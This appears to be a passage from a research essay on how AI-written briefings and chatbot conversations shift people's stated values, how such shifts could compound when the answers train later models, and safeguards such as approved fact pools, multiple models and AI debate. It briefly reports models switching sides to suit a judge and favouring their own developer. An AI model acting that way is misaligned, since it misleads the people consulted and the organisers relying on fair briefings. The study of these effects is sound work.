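The questionnaire describes people with different priorities and asks participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each one resembles them. Rahman and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for *personal focus*. The score is positive if a participant gives more weight to success, power and independence than to security, tradition and concern for others, and negative if they give less.

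All four groups began with a negative average, and the three that talked to a model moved to a positive one in the second round. Compared with the control group, which read a fixed text, they moved by 0.31 points (Gemini), 0.38 (Claude) and 0.43 (ChatGPT). These shifts equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' initial scores differed. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to between 64th and 70th place, counting from the lowest score. In the third round, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

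Most of the shift came from participants rating success and power higher. Their ratings of concern for others hardly fell, but the standard scoring method subtracts each person's average rating, so concern for others seemed to drop when that average rose. A developer who saw only the final scores might conclude that talking to a chatbot had made people care less about others, which is not what they reported.

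Participants' ratings of the model's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not significantly predict whose values shifted. This is a problem for organisers who offer favourable evaluations as proof that a briefing was fair.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on the priorities of the rich Western societies that produced most of their training text. All three models moved people in the same direction, which fits this explanation, but testing it would require a model with different leanings. There are also simpler explanations. People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than the control group, and a live model could bring up considerations the fixed text left out.

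Because the control group also read AI-written text, the experiment would not detect any shift that the text itself caused. A written briefing is more like what the control group received, so the result is most relevant to chatbots that answer participants' questions.

### Why it matters when people answer

Suppose a company lets people discuss a proposed rule with a chatbot and then immediately asks whether the rule should put the individual or the community first. If they respond as Rahman's participants did, their answers will lean towards the individual. An hour later, their answers might be different. If the company trains a model on the first answers, the model could retain for years a shift that lasted minutes in the participants.

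The immediate answers can be useful because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, the values on a person's mind while she makes a judgment predict her choice especially well. If the company wanted to know what people do just after consulting a chatbot, it should ask them then. But a rule for a chatbot applies to many people over a long time, so the company presumably wants to base it on values that last longer than a conversation.

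Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. An earlier measurement captures only the raw preference that the briefing is meant to improve. A delayed one is more useful because it helps separate what people learned from what the conversation merely brought to mind. For example, someone who learns that foreign aid is 1% of the budget will probably still know it a week later.

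However, the experiment doesn't show how long a company would have to wait. The third round came only minutes after the second and used a new dilemma, so the change of subject may have ended the shift. Asking people about the original dilemma a week later might bring the shift back. The shift also faded less than it seems to have. Between the second and third rounds, the scores of the groups that had talked to a model fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's score rose by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing of the gap came from the control group's rise. Answering the questionnaire repeatedly may have raised everyone's score a little, or the fixed text may have had a slow effect.

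The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

### What models can do when told to persuade

In most experiments on AI and opinion, researchers tell a model to persuade people of a given position. The results show how far a designer who wanted a particular answer could shift people's views, so they are closer to an upper limit on a briefing's effect than to the effect of an ordinary briefing.

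Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's own moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

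Experiments during election campaigns also support this. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that using more facts led to more mistakes. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded, because another model told to make up information made more false claims without persuading people any better. An organiser who removed every false sentence from a dense, one-sided briefing would therefore probably not remove most of its effect.

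A conversation with a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

A second series of experiments compared models with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

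The models beat the debaters by writing more, and faster. They wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell when a model's claims were false. Their belief that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

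This matters for any exercise in which a chatbot answers questions alongside human experts. Even if the chatbot and a professor had equally good evidence on opposite sides, the chatbot could present several times as much of it in the same 15 minutes, so giving them equal time would not make them equally influential.

Participants might have said they agreed just to please the researchers. But in another of these experiments, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

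Most of the effect on opinions wears off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The choice of model also matters. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Two juries with the same question and the same chatbot instructions could therefore change their views by different amounts if their chatbots used different models.

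### Why field results are less reassuring for organised exercises

People outside experiments rarely sit through fifteen minutes of political argument with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without such a session. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

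The covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks, whereas the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them.

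The organisers of a preference-elicitation exercise do arrange the conversation. They pay people to attend, give them the material and ask for an answer at the end. The 21-point result is therefore more relevant to a briefing that argues for something, even though the 1-point result may be the better guide to everyday life. The covert arguments may have had so little effect because the policy rarely came up. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a subtle slant in a briefing that everyone reads.

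*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A selective briefing falls somewhere between the two, because participants can inspect every reason it contains but can't use facts they never saw to reject it.

### Whether plain information moves people

Most designers would tell a model to inform people and let them reach their own conclusions. The evidence is mixed on whether briefings written this way still change people's opinions.

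*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that only provided information with models told to argue a side. Arguing had a large effect. Providing information had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversations, found that people's opinions shifted even when the model wasn't told to persuade them.

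Facts can change minds even when no one is trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to a model that offered relevant facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade them. Their belief fell by about 12 points, roughly as much as when researchers told the model to change people's minds. Facts are especially likely to reduce belief in a conspiracy theory, because nearly all the evidence is on one side. On a question like the street closure, the effect would depend on which facts the model picked.

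In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the facts fixed and change only the framing. They asked 336 Americans to rate how much the country should spend on defence, from 1 to 8, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate budget information, but one appealed to thrift and domestic needs, one stressed that a strong defence protects the economy, and one stayed neutral.

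| Chatbot | Average change in preferred defence spending |
|---|---|
| Framed towards a decrease | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Framed towards an increase | +0.18 |

The gap between the two framed chatbots is too large to be chance, but the gap between the neutral chatbot and the one favouring cuts could be chance. The researchers also told both framed chatbots to persuade people, so the effect may come from the arguments the chatbots chose as well as from the framing.

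Wise and colleagues also report a *backfire effect*, in which people move away from a position because a chatbot argues for it. After talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more defence spending than before, compared with 9 of 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people is weak evidence for the effect, so designers shouldn't count on participants to resist a slant they dislike.

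Telling participants that AI wrote the briefing may not help them resist it either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive it was. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more specific warning. They told some people that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief about economics. The warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and people argued back more. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful, so the warning made people resist information that was probably accurate. It might have worked just as well against a slanted briefing, so an organiser would need to know whether her briefing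 was accurate or slanted before deciding to use such a warning.

### What people learn

AI briefings also have benefits. Many people would never read a 40-page document about energy policy but would ask a chatbot what a heat pump costs. In a 2025 study, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot about political issues increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones, about as much as searching the internet did. Internet search is a fair comparison because people usually use it when they want to know more about a public question.

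In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34% of people who got no warning completely gave up a mistaken belief after one short conversation about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison counted a belief as mistaken if it contradicted the consensus among academic economists. This standard works well for the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, which is about revenue, but less well for claims about the benefits of rent control, which depend partly on whose benefits count. A tenant might accept everything economists say about housing supply and still care more about staying in her flat.

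Participants' own reports of learning are weaker evidence than quiz results. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that gives voting advice tended to agree that they understood politics better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People who already liked AI reported larger gains, but they may have learned more or just given more generous ratings. The finding that false claims make people feel informed is another reason to use a quiz.

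A good quiz score doesn't rule out the possibility that a briefing steered its readers. Residents who read Briefing A in the town's vote would do better on a quiz about the street than residents who read nothing, but the briefing also raised support for the closure by 20 points.

### When the answers train the next model

Each slant described so far affected one set of answers. In a value-elicitation pipeline, those answers can also shape the next model, which may then brief the next group of participants. Leike's plan would work this way if a developer repeated it with each new model. OpenAI's 2025 study did so in part, since people's rankings of a model's answers led to changes in the Model Spec.

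Simple arithmetic shows what might happen over several rounds. Suppose that 50% of people would want chatbots to remember past conversations if they considered the question without the model's help. Let *g* be the model's gap from that view, in percentage points. A model whose own position corresponds to 60% has a gap of 10. Let *a* be the share of the gap that the briefing passes on to participants, and let *b* be any fresh lean that enters in each round, for example from new training text or from the way staff reword the results. If the next model learns exactly what participants report, plus the fresh lean, then:

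next gap = *ag* + *b*

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, the briefing moves participants 3 points, from 50% to 53%. The next model learns 53%, so its gap is 3 points. Its briefing moves the next participants 0.9 points, and the gap soon disappears. The participants correct the model because they accept only part of its lean each time.

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4, the gap never disappears:

| Model | *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 4 | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 4, starting with no gap |
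|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Fourth | 0.27 | 8.25 | 7 |
| Eventually | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The gap stops changing when each round adds as much as the participants remove. Then *g* = *ag* + *b*, so *g* = *b*/(1 − *a*) = 4/0.5 = 8. The gap settles at 8 points whatever its starting size, even if the first model is neutral. If people had answered without the model's briefing, *a* would be 0 and the gap would be 4 in every later round, so the loop doubles the fresh lean. With *a* = 0.9, the loop would multiply it by ten.

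All these numbers are invented, and the experiments above don't provide real ones. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no effect, which suggests that *a* could be close to zero for a purely informative chat, while Rahman's results suggest that it could be higher just after a conversation. If so, waiting would lower it. Suppose 40% of a briefing's effect remains after a month, as in Hackenburg's 2025 experiment. A company that waited a month would reduce *a* from 0.5 to 0.2, and the gap would settle at 5 points instead of 8.

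The result also depends on several assumptions that could easily fail. One is that *a* stays the same whatever the size of the gap. People might notice a large slant and argue with it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did after a warning, and then *a* would fall as the gap grew. Another is that *b* always favours the same side. If it switched sides between rounds, much of it would cancel out.

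The formula also holds only if training copies people's answers without distortion. Wise and colleagues describe experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which algorithms learned from slightly biased human judgments, and people who then used the algorithms became more biased over time. If training tripled any lean in the answers, an *a* of 0.5 would act like 1.5. Even with no new lean, a gap of 10 would grow to 15 and then 22.5. Glickman and Sharot also found that accurate algorithms made people more accurate, so a loop can spread improvements as well as errors.

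Real people also have to keep answering. If simulated participants replaced them, as in Leike's plan, and fully shared the model's lean, *a* would be 1 and nothing would correct the model. With a fresh lean of 4 each round, the gap would grow from 10 to 14, then 18, and so on.

The hardest assumption to check is that the view people would reach without the model stays the same. Someone who gets no AI briefing may still have used the same model all year. If everyday use had already moved everyone 5 points towards the model's position, a comparison with unbriefed people would understate the gap by 5 points. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment moved people by only 1 point in eight weeks, so such drift would probably be slow on any single issue.

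## Ways to divide control over an AI-written briefing

A slant can build up over several rounds if a company's model briefs people and the company trains its next model on their answers. The company can reduce this risk by giving up some control over the briefing. Suppose it wants 500 people to say whether its chatbot should remember users from one conversation to the next. In the simplest arrangement, the company's model finds the facts, writes the briefing and answers participants' questions. Six safeguards would each take away part of that control.

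| Safeguard | Who gains control | Steering it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Approved fact pool | A panel of people who disagree about memory | Invented facts, and convenient ones that nobody checked |
| Common core briefing | Whoever writes the core | Different facts for different participants |
| Several models | Other developers | A slant peculiar to one model |
| Debate between models | An advocate for each side | Omissions that help one side |
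| Participants' requests | Participants | Omissions that participants can think of |
| Independent choice of briefer | A body outside the company | Slants that serve the company |

### Let opponents approve the facts

Before any model starts writing, the company could ask a panel to agree on the fact pool, a list of statements that each have a source. The panel might include a privacy campaigner, a product designer and someone who uses a chatbot to cope with a poor memory. The model would be allowed to use only those statements.

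Software can enforce part of this rule. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about AI laws and policies from a library of 3,653 documents. It links each factual statement to a passage and removes statements that no passage supports. In a test with 360 questions, its searches found about 83% of the relevant passages, so a briefing could have a source for every sentence and still leave out something important.

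The panel also needs a rule for settling disagreements. If every statement required unanimous approval, the product designer could exclude the fact that a court may order the company to hand over stored conversations just by calling it irrelevant, without denying it. A better rule is that members must agree on whether a statement is true, but any one of them can decide that it is relevant.

This makes the pool longer, which gives the model more to choose from. With 200 approved statements and two pages to fill, the model would still do most of the selecting. The panel can limit this by requiring the model to include the statements that every member would object to leaving out.

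An approved pool does little to control order and wording, which the models in the JANUS test changed to suit an institution's goal. The panel should therefore also read the finished briefing, even if the developer has trained the model to treat opposing sides consistently.

The choice of panel matters because a model that keeps to a one-sided pool of facts will give one-sided answers. In a city-planning experiment reported in *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) drew two chatbots' facts from the city of Lausanne's own planning documents. The chatbots almost always kept to these facts, yet some participants saw them as a "salesperson" for the project. The chatbots' manner may also have given that impression, since several participants found them too eager to agree.

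### Give everyone the same core

Hausladen and colleagues' experiment also tested a way to combine a shared briefing with personal answers. They asked 200 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, to imagine living in a fictional city that planned to redesign a street. Everyone received the same information about residents, traffic, parking, trees, biodiversity and paving, either as text and pictures or as a narrated video. Participants could then ask one chatbot for facts and discuss their views with another before voting on the plan.

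The shared briefing left out the cost and the construction time, as the city's official documents had. Flo could provide both facts if asked, but only 36% of participants asked about the cost and 15% about the time, so most people voted without this information. Because about 96% approved the plan, the experiment can't show whether hearing the cost would have changed many votes on a closer question.

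For the memory briefing, the core might explain what the chatbot stores, why this is useful and how to delete it. Suppose 200 of the 500 participants also ask whether hackers could steal the stored conversations. After hearing the answer, 30% of them support memory, compared with 60% of the 300 who did not ask, so overall support is 48%. If the answer caused the whole difference, giving it to everyone would reduce support to 30%. If the people who asked were already warier and the answer changed nothing, support would stay at 48%. The company can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is correct.

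Two people who ask the same question may also get different replies. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that a model's openness to an argument depends partly on who is making it.

The chatbot could easily affect opinions more than the core does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 43.8% of participants said talking to a model had changed their views on questions from Meta's forum about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations more persuasive than written messages. Their participants talked for seven turns on average, although they could have stopped after two.

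The company can make the answers more comparable by giving everyone who asks a common question the same approved reply, word for word. It can also run a pilot and move popular questions into the core. If a third of the pilot group asks about hackers, everyone in the main group should probably read the answer, whether or not they ask. Hausladen and colleagues recommend piloting material on people outside the population that will later be consulted. They argue that simulated participants could suggest possible questions but could not show how many real people need to ask them.

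A chatbot restricted to approved facts will fail to answer some reasonable questions. Several participants complained that Flo did not really answer theirs. A general-purpose model could answer nearly anything, but the panel could not check its answers in advance.

If the company waits a week before asking for people's views so that the chatbot's influence can fade, participants might lose the information along with the slant, unless they can reread the core before they answer. Hausladen and colleagues cite a study of BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures, in which people's gains in knowledge had disappeared a week later.

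### Use models from several developers

The company could have three developers' models each write a briefing from the same pool, and give each version to a third of the participants. If one model described memory too favourably, only a third of the answers would be affected. Another model might also describe it too unfavourably, which would cancel some of the effect.

How much this helps depends on how similar the models' slants are. Suppose the slants vary around zero and have the same typical size, measured as a standard deviation. If *r* is the correlation between any two models' slants, using *n* models multiplies the typical slant of the overall result by:

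√((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*)

With three unrelated models, *r* is 0 and the typical slant falls by 42%. With three models and *r* = 0.78, it falls by only 8%, and adding more models could not bring the total reduction above 12%.

The figure of 0.78 comes from forecasting rather than briefings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests the errors are correlated because the models learned from much of the same internet text and their developers used similar feedback training. But part of the correlation comes from how the researchers measured error. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The correlation between slants in briefings could be much lower.

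Other evidence suggests that models from different companies share some leanings. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper in favour of using AI to support public deliberation, cites research showing that models lean towards Western values and that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. An organiser who picks the three best models may therefore get less variety than she expects.

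An organizer who has three models draft the briefing can compare the drafts before participants read them. If only one draft mentions that people who share a tablet could see each other's stored conversations, the panel can decide whether the others should mention it too. This takes more of the panel's time, and it doesn't help with a fact that all three models leave out.

### Let two models argue opposite sides

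The company could also have one model argue for memory and another against it in front of each participant. As with human advocates, each model could strengthen its case by mentioning what the other left out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such debates as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI, where the three worked, illustrated the idea with a choice of holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Someone who had heard only from the second model would not have learned this.

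Debaters can also reduce a long argument to one point that the judge can check. An argument about privacy, for example, might depend on whether the company keeps deleted memories in its backups. A participant could settle that by reading one line of the privacy policy.

Debate favours the truth only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether this would hold for claims that people cannot easily check. Most experiments since have used questions with known answers, and their results have been mixed. In early tests, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text.

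Two more recent studies with human judges found a benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after questioning either two opposed AI advisers or a single one. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about.

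| Subject and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science, two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate was also less likely than a single adviser to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Among participants with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. The science result is less impressive than it looks because participants chose between two answers and would have got half right by guessing.

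The single adviser was also a weak competitor, because it had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that assigning positions this way can put a single adviser at an artificial disadvantage. The two studies are therefore good evidence that two opposed advisers are better than one that may be arguing for something false, but they don't show that a debate is better than an honest attempt at a neutral briefing.

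Debate has helped most when the advisers can read a source that the judge can't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in one such experiment arose because a single adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Participants in the memory exercise would be in a similar position, since they can't inspect how the company stores conversations. Both advocates would need access to the company's technical documents. Otherwise, the one arguing against memory couldn't expose what the other concealed.

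### What debate does when there is no right answer

Whether a chatbot should remember its users depends on values as well as facts, so nobody can score participants' answers as correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested AI debates on such questions. They asked four models for their views on moral and other contested questions, and kept 145 questions on which the models' answers were stable. The models then debated these questions, and another AI model picked the winner.

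Models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had already expressed. When they took turns, the judge usually favoured the second speaker. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates when both sides spoke at the same time. Human judges might react differently, but all three effects could distort the memory debate.

The company can cancel out two of them on average by varying which model argues for memory, and which side speaks last, between participants. This would not correct for the models' own views, because if both models favour memory, the case for memory will tend to be more persuasive in every version of the debate.

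Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after describing the judge to them. The models often abandoned their earlier view for the one that seemed to suit the judge. The organiser should therefore assign the sides and tell the advocates nothing about the participant.

Participants should know which side each advocate has to defend. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a UK experiment in which telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. Such a warning is more useful than a plain "AI-generated" label, which made no difference in the American experiment on political messages. If the warning weakens both advocates equally, participants will rely more on their own views, but the stronger advocate will still have more influence.

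### Limit how much each advocate can say

A model can gain influence just by writing more. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,947 discussions in which five AI agents, each representing one simulated person, discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy. Another model then wrote the group's budget.

The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one its person wanted. If *p* is the person's percentage for a priority and *g* is the group's, the match is:

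100 − ½ × the sum of |*p* − *g*| over the four priorities

For example, someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 for each priority has a match of 80.

Agents had more influence when they spoke later, and when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their person's preferences in numbers. Instructions to argue more analytically made no detectable difference.

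Anthis and colleagues then ran another 6,000 discussions using only Google's Gemini models. Every ten extra words per message improved the match by 0.36 points. The match averaged 73.9 for the agent that spoke first and 75.7 for the one that spoke fifth. By comparison, having an agent in the discussion at all improved the match by 6.2 points. Going from the shortest messages, about five words, to the longest, about 100, would add roughly 3.4 points, more than half that gain.

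The people were simulated and a model wrote the budget, so these results show what influences an AI writer. Human readers might skip long messages. But in the experiment with elite debaters, a model limited to human length and speed did no better than practised opponents, which suggests that length influences people too.

In the memory debate, the organiser could give each advocate 300 words and choose at random who speaks last. Anthis and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a similar "speaking budget", such as a maximum number of turns that agents can use when they like. A word limit would still favour a side with one strong point.

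If an organiser uses different developers' models for the two sides, differences in the models' influence are another reason to swap them between participants. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

### Let participants ask for more

Participants could also decide what the briefing covers next. After reading the core, they submit questions, and the panel adds the answers to the pool. The company publishes every question along with the reason for any refusal, so it can't quietly ignore an awkward one.

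This works less well for facts that participants don't know to ask about. People considering chatbot memory would probably ask about hackers and advertising, but few would ask whether a chatbot that remembers its users for longer also agrees with them more often.

Sharing questions helps because only one person has to think of each one. If each of 20 participants has a 10% chance of thinking of a question, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will ask it, and then everyone can read the answer. Recruiting people with different experiences helps for the same reason. Someone who has lived with a controlling partner might ask who else could read the chatbot's memories, which might not occur to 20 software engineers. But sharing doesn't help with questions that nobody in the group thinks of.

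The organiser can also show participants all the headings in the fact pool. A person who sees "Court orders" or "Agreement with users" can then open that entry even if they didn't know it existed. Whoever writes the headings gains some influence, since "Court orders" sounds more alarming than "Legal compliance".

A model could suggest questions instead, but this gives control back to the model. In a study with 24 people, Gaikwad and colleagues found that the system's suggested questions influenced which parts of two AI bills people explored. Participants took the system's citations as a sign that answers had a basis in the text, but rarely opened them. Organisers should therefore expect few participants to check sources.

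Participants who find this too much work could have an AI agent ask questions for them. In a separate study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people tried three ways of contributing to a budget for AI safety. They rated speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, having an agent speak for them at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone at 6.1. An agent may be an acceptable substitute for people with little time, but it could fail to ask the question its user would have cared about most.

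### Keep the company from choosing the briefer

The company could let an outside body, such as a university, choose the model, write its instructions and appoint the panel. The company would pay for the exercise and answer technical questions in writing. It could object publicly to a mistake in the briefing but could not edit the text.

This removes the most direct conflict of interest. A company that hopes to sell a chatbot with memory has a reason to choose a model that makes memory sound appealing, and some models already give more favourable answers about their own developer. It also changes the feedback loop, because the company's model no longer writes the briefing for the people whose answers will train its successor.

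Choosing another company's model helps only if its slant is different. In the earlier example, the company's model settled 8 points away from people's unbriefed view. A neutral outside model would reduce that gap to 4 points. If the outside model leaned 8 points the same way, participants would pass on 4 of those points, each round would add another 4, and the gap would still be 8.

A rival developer's model may not be different enough, because the rival probably sells chatbots with memory too. The outside body could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. No company could then secretly change the instructions or adjust the answers during the exercise. However, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that open-weight models switch sides more often than closed ones when a question's political vocabulary changes.

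Independence also has practical drawbacks. The company's engineers know best how long a deleted memory stays in the backups, and an outside body that distrusts them may get such details wrong. If it trusts them completely, they can leave out whatever nobody asks about. The body may also hope that the company will hire it again, which gives it a reason to avoid results that embarrass the company. That incentive would be weaker if several companies each paid a fixed fee into a common fund in advance.

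The outside body also needs a say in the question, because the wording can limit the answers. Asking *how* a chatbot should remember users, as in Meta's 2024 question about personalised agents, assumes that it should remember them.

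## Testing whether a result depends on its briefing

A company could adopt all six safeguards and still not know how much its briefing had affected people's answers. It can find out directly by giving different people different briefings and asking them all the same question. Unlike JANUS, which compares texts that a model wrote from the same facts, this test compares the readers' answers.

Suppose the company asks whether its chatbot should remember users unless they switch memory off. The test would work like this:

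1. The organiser recruits teams with different outlooks, such as a privacy group, a university department and the company's own product designers.
2. Each team chooses its own facts and writes a briefing of the same length.
3. A panel checks the briefings before anyone has seen a result. It rejects false statements, and omissions that people on every side would object to.
4. The organiser assigns participants to the briefings at random, so that only chance makes one group different from another at the start.
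5. Everyone answers the same questions, and the organiser compares the groups.

The results for two proposals might look like this:

| Who wrote the briefing | People | Memory should be on by default | The chatbot should say when it uses an old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy group | 600 | 44% | 66% |
| University department | 600 | 52% | 65% |
| Product designers | 600 | 61% | 63% |
| All three together | 1,800 | 52.3% | 64.7% |

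If the company published only the pooled figure for the first proposal, it would report an apparent narrow majority of 52.3% in support, with a sampling margin of about 2.3 points. That margin covers only chance variation in who took part. Support differs by 17 points between the highest and lowest briefing groups, with a majority against memory after one briefing and for it after the other two. If the briefings made no difference, a gap of 7 points or more would occur by chance only about one time in 20.

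It would be fairer to calculate the margin by treating the three briefings as a sample of all those that competent teams might have written. The three results have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so the usual formula for the average of three measurements gives a margin of 4.3 × 8.5/√3, or about 21 points. The margin is wide because three briefings reveal little about the others that teams could have written. Ten briefings that varied as much, with 180 people each, would use the same 1,800 participants and reduce the margin to between 6 and 7 points. More briefings are therefore usually better than bigger groups.

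Support for the second proposal is much more consistent. Its three results differ by 3 points, about as much as chance would produce, and a clear majority supports it after every briefing. This is good evidence that support doesn't depend on which of the three teams wrote the briefing. As with the eight electricity polls, though, all three briefings might have left out the same fact.

Results can also agree because nobody read the briefings carefully. In a study of how much people would pay to restore a wetland, Czajkowski, Hanley and colleagues (2014) gave participants a nine-question quiz about flooding and wetlands, randomly varied how much information each person then received, and repeated the quiz at the end. An organiser could take a low score on the second quiz as a warning that people had not absorbed the briefing.

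Averages can also hide sensitivity to the briefing. *Valuing Injury to Natural Resources* (Hoehn, 2000) found that the same information made some people think environmental damage was worse than they had believed and others think it was less bad. Suppose that after one briefing, 70% of frequent chatbot users and 34% of everyone else support memory, and after another, 52% of each group does. If the groups are the same size, overall support is 52% both times, even though support within each group differs by 18 percentage points between the briefings.

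The test needs more people than most assemblies have. An assembly of 90 testing three briefings would have only 30 members per briefing, giving each result a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Surveys and online deliberative polls can be large enough. In *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), organisers recruited 1,774 people and randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of discussion or to reading alone. Everyone got the same background material, but organisers could randomly assign different briefings in the same way. A deliberative poll would need somewhat more people than a survey, because members of a discussion group influence each other, so their answers are not independent.

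### What happened when rival teams designed the same study

The closest precedents are studies of how far an experiment's result depends on who designs it. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), 15 research teams independently wrote materials to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgments, negotiation and unconscious thinking. The organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to one version of each study. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Differences in the teams' skill explained almost none of the variation.

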